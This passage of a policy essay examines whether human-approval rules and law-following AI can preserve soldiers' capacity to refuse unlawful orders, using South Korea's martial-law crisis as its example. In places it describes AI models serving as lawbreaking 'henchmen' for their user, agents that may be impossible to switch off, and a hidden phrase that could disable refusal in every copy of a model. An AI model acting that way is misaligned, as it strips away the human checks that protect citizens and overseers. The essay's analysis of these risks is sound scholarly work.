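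A rule that a person must approve each operation would preserve much less of this leverage than it seems to. Suppose a leader needs ten unit commanders to carry out an illegal order, and each has a 90% chance of obeying, whatever the others do. The chance that all ten obey is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If machines run the units and only one such person has to approve, the chance rises to 90%, or higher if the leader chooses that person. Real commanders influence one another, so the true gap could be larger or smaller. Even so, most of the army's capacity to refuse could disappear while a law requiring human approval stayed fully in force.

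### The case for leaving the exemptions alone

Defenders can argue that the exemptions affect only a small part of life. The decisions that shape most people's lives concern jobs, loans, benefits, schooling, medical care and criminal charges, and civilian rules can cover all of them. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $1.07 trillion for the American military, which it puts at only 3.22% of GDP. But spending is a poor measure of power, because a few hundred soldiers in the right building can matter more than the other 97% of the economy.

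A better argument is that institutions can control an army without a person in each of its decisions. The US Constitution forbids Congress to fund the army for more than two years at a time, and Congress actually votes on the money every year. Courts can punish people who misuse the army. Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea* reports that a trial court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for insurrection in February 2026 and his defence minister to 30 years. Yoon and the prosecution both appealed. Kim (2026) reports in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* that the court upheld a separate seven-year sentence in July.

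These controls work best on people. The next South Korean general whom a president asks to storm parliament will remember that 30-year prison sentence, but the threat of prison can't deter a drone. Soldiers eventually go home if nobody pays them, while a drone that the army already owns needs only power and maintenance. Courts also act late. The Constitutional Court took 111 days to decide the impeachment case, and it might never have heard the case if the Assembly's members had been in custody. Institutions saved South Korea partly because enough of the people in uniform held back for a few hours.

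Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* shows a society sliding into catastrophe without serious opposition, with feedback that only makes things worse. Real societies notice what is happening to them and fight back, so a trend may reverse or stop. The crowd outside the parliament in Seoul is a good example. But *Gradual Disempowerment* does consider protest, and warns that an AI-run security service might predict unrest and shut it down before it had any effect. Jedlička's objection is therefore most convincing while a government still needs people to police the streets. It gives good reason to doubt that the slide is inevitable, but less reason to think people could undo it once it was complete.

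The last argument for exempting the military is that a state that loses a war also loses its civilian rules. In the parts of Ukraine that Russia occupies, Ukrainian courts can no longer enforce anyone's rights. If requiring human approval slows an army and makes defeat more likely, exempting the army may be the best way to protect the right to a human decision everywhere else.

The strength of this argument depends on the risk that the country loses a major war and the risk that its government turns the army on its citizens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has a 5% chance of a major war, and that exempting its army cuts the chance of losing that war from 40% to 30%. The exemption then lowers the overall chance of defeat by half a percentage point. If conquest and dictatorship are equally bad, the exemption is worth having unless it raises the second risk by more than that.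 A country like Estonia, with a powerful and hostile neighbour, would put the first risk much higher than Portugal would.

The calculation also leaves out how the enemy would respond. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that preserving human authority, even in hostile countries, may serve collective security better than unchecked AI. Both sides are safer when enemy officers can doubt an order, but one country's exemption gives its rivals a reason to take those officers out of the decision.

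The argument justifies exempting only what helps to win wars, so it doesn't cover software that vets job applicants for an intelligence agency or systems that monitor the country's own citizens.

### Human control over force at home

Some people accept exemptions for the battlefield but want separate rules for what armies and security services do at home. The competitive argument has little force against such rules. Requiring a person to approve each use of force against a crowd in the capital gives foreign armies almost no advantage, and it protects people where their own government is the danger.

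Several American proposals from 2026 would partly achieve this. The Senate committee's draft defence bill would ban using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill, summarised in Congress.wiki's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026), would restrict domestic monitoring and targeting that lacks a legal basis specific to the individual. It would also prohibit autonomous lethal force unless the defence secretary personally signed a written waiver. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would require a senior defence official's approval for each of a list of "high-consequence actions", including domestic surveillance, Gizmodo's *Democrats Want a Military AI Restriction Law Following Anthropic's Pentagon Fallout* reports.

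A bipartisan House bill would write human oversight of AI weapons into federal law but exempt missile defence (Axios, *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons*, 2026). Missile defence is one of the few tasks where waiting for a person could plainly lose a battle, so the sponsors seem to have matched their exemption to the competitive penalty much more closely than the EU did. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the yearly defence bill, but the Senate's version had cleared only the committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026).

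The main objection is that the official who has to approve a waiver may be the one giving the order. In South Korea the defence minister passed on the president's instructions to send the troops, so a waiver that only he could sign would not have delayed him. Such rules can stop a careless contractor or a rogue officer, but they do little against a government that is itself breaking the constitution. To stop such a government, the law would have to require consent from somebody the president can't dismiss, such as a judge or the leaders of parliament, or require enough human crew that an illegal operation would need many willing people.

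Enforcement would be difficult even then. A government can bring home the machines it bought for a foreign war, and outsiders may not learn that it has. A president can also declare a protest an insurrection. American law has barred the army from most police work since 1878, but the Insurrection Act lets the president set that bar aside.

### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

Another proposal accepts that machines will replace people and tries to build the capacity to refuse into the machines. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues for AI agents designed to obey human laws. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) explains what this would mean for governments. It warns of "AI henchmen", systems so loyal to their user that they would break the law whenever it helped the user. Its example comes from a dissent by Justice Sonia Sotomayor,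 who imagined a president ordering the navy's SEAL Team Six to assassinate a political rival. Human commandos would have a legal duty to refuse and would risk prison if they obeyed, while AI henchmen would face neither constraint.

O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan would first make AI agents "legal actors", which have duties under the law but not necessarily any rights. Congress could then fund government agents only on condition that they follow the law, and agencies would have to prove that they do in a set test before using them. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan insist on this requirement only for the state's most coercive domestic powers, such as surveillance, policing, prosecution and prisons. This again keeps the rule away from the battlefield, where it would be most burdensome.

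*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) explains why punishing AI agents after the fact may not be enough. Companies may be reluctant to build in penalties that lose them business, very capable agents may be impossible to switch off, and the threat of a penalty may not deter an agent. An agent that treats the law as binding would not need that threat to comply.

The main objection comes from South Korea. Parsons thinks soldiers there had a moral duty to refuse, but concedes that the law may have required them to continue, because a president may declare martial law and they could not have known that this declaration was defective. A law-following machine might therefore have cleared the chamber. Software does have the advantage that it could check the constitution in seconds and find that the Assembly has a right to vote on martial law. But the declaration's validity also depended on whether the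 country faced an actual crisis that the police could not handle, a test Hong describes in *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*. A machine that relied on the government for its facts could easily have got that wrong.

*The Military Officer's Oath to Disobey Lawful but Unethical Orders* (Braver, 2026) describes a professional code that gives officers reasons both to obey and to refuse orders that are lawful but unethical. If a ruler who controlled the legislature changed the law to permit such an order, human soldiers might still refuse it, but a machine bound only by law would have no basis for refusing.

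*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a narrower design, a "legal interlock" that blocks any attack outside the approved mission plan. The commander and a legal officer, not the machine, decide whether the attack is lawful. This should help against a weapon that strays from its task, but it would not have helped in Seoul, where the mission itself was the problem.

Armies have their own reason to object to weapons that can refuse orders. If a weapon won't fire when it detects a hospital, the enemy will try to make an ammunition store look like one. Commanders would have to trust that the machine refuses only when it should, and citizens would have to trust that nobody has installed a secret phrase that switches the refusal off, a danger O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan themselves raise. A plot that depends on ten human commanders has ten separate chances to fail, but if it depends on ten thousand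 copies of one model, a single hidden instruction may make them all obey. They may also all refuse, which would be better than any army has managed.
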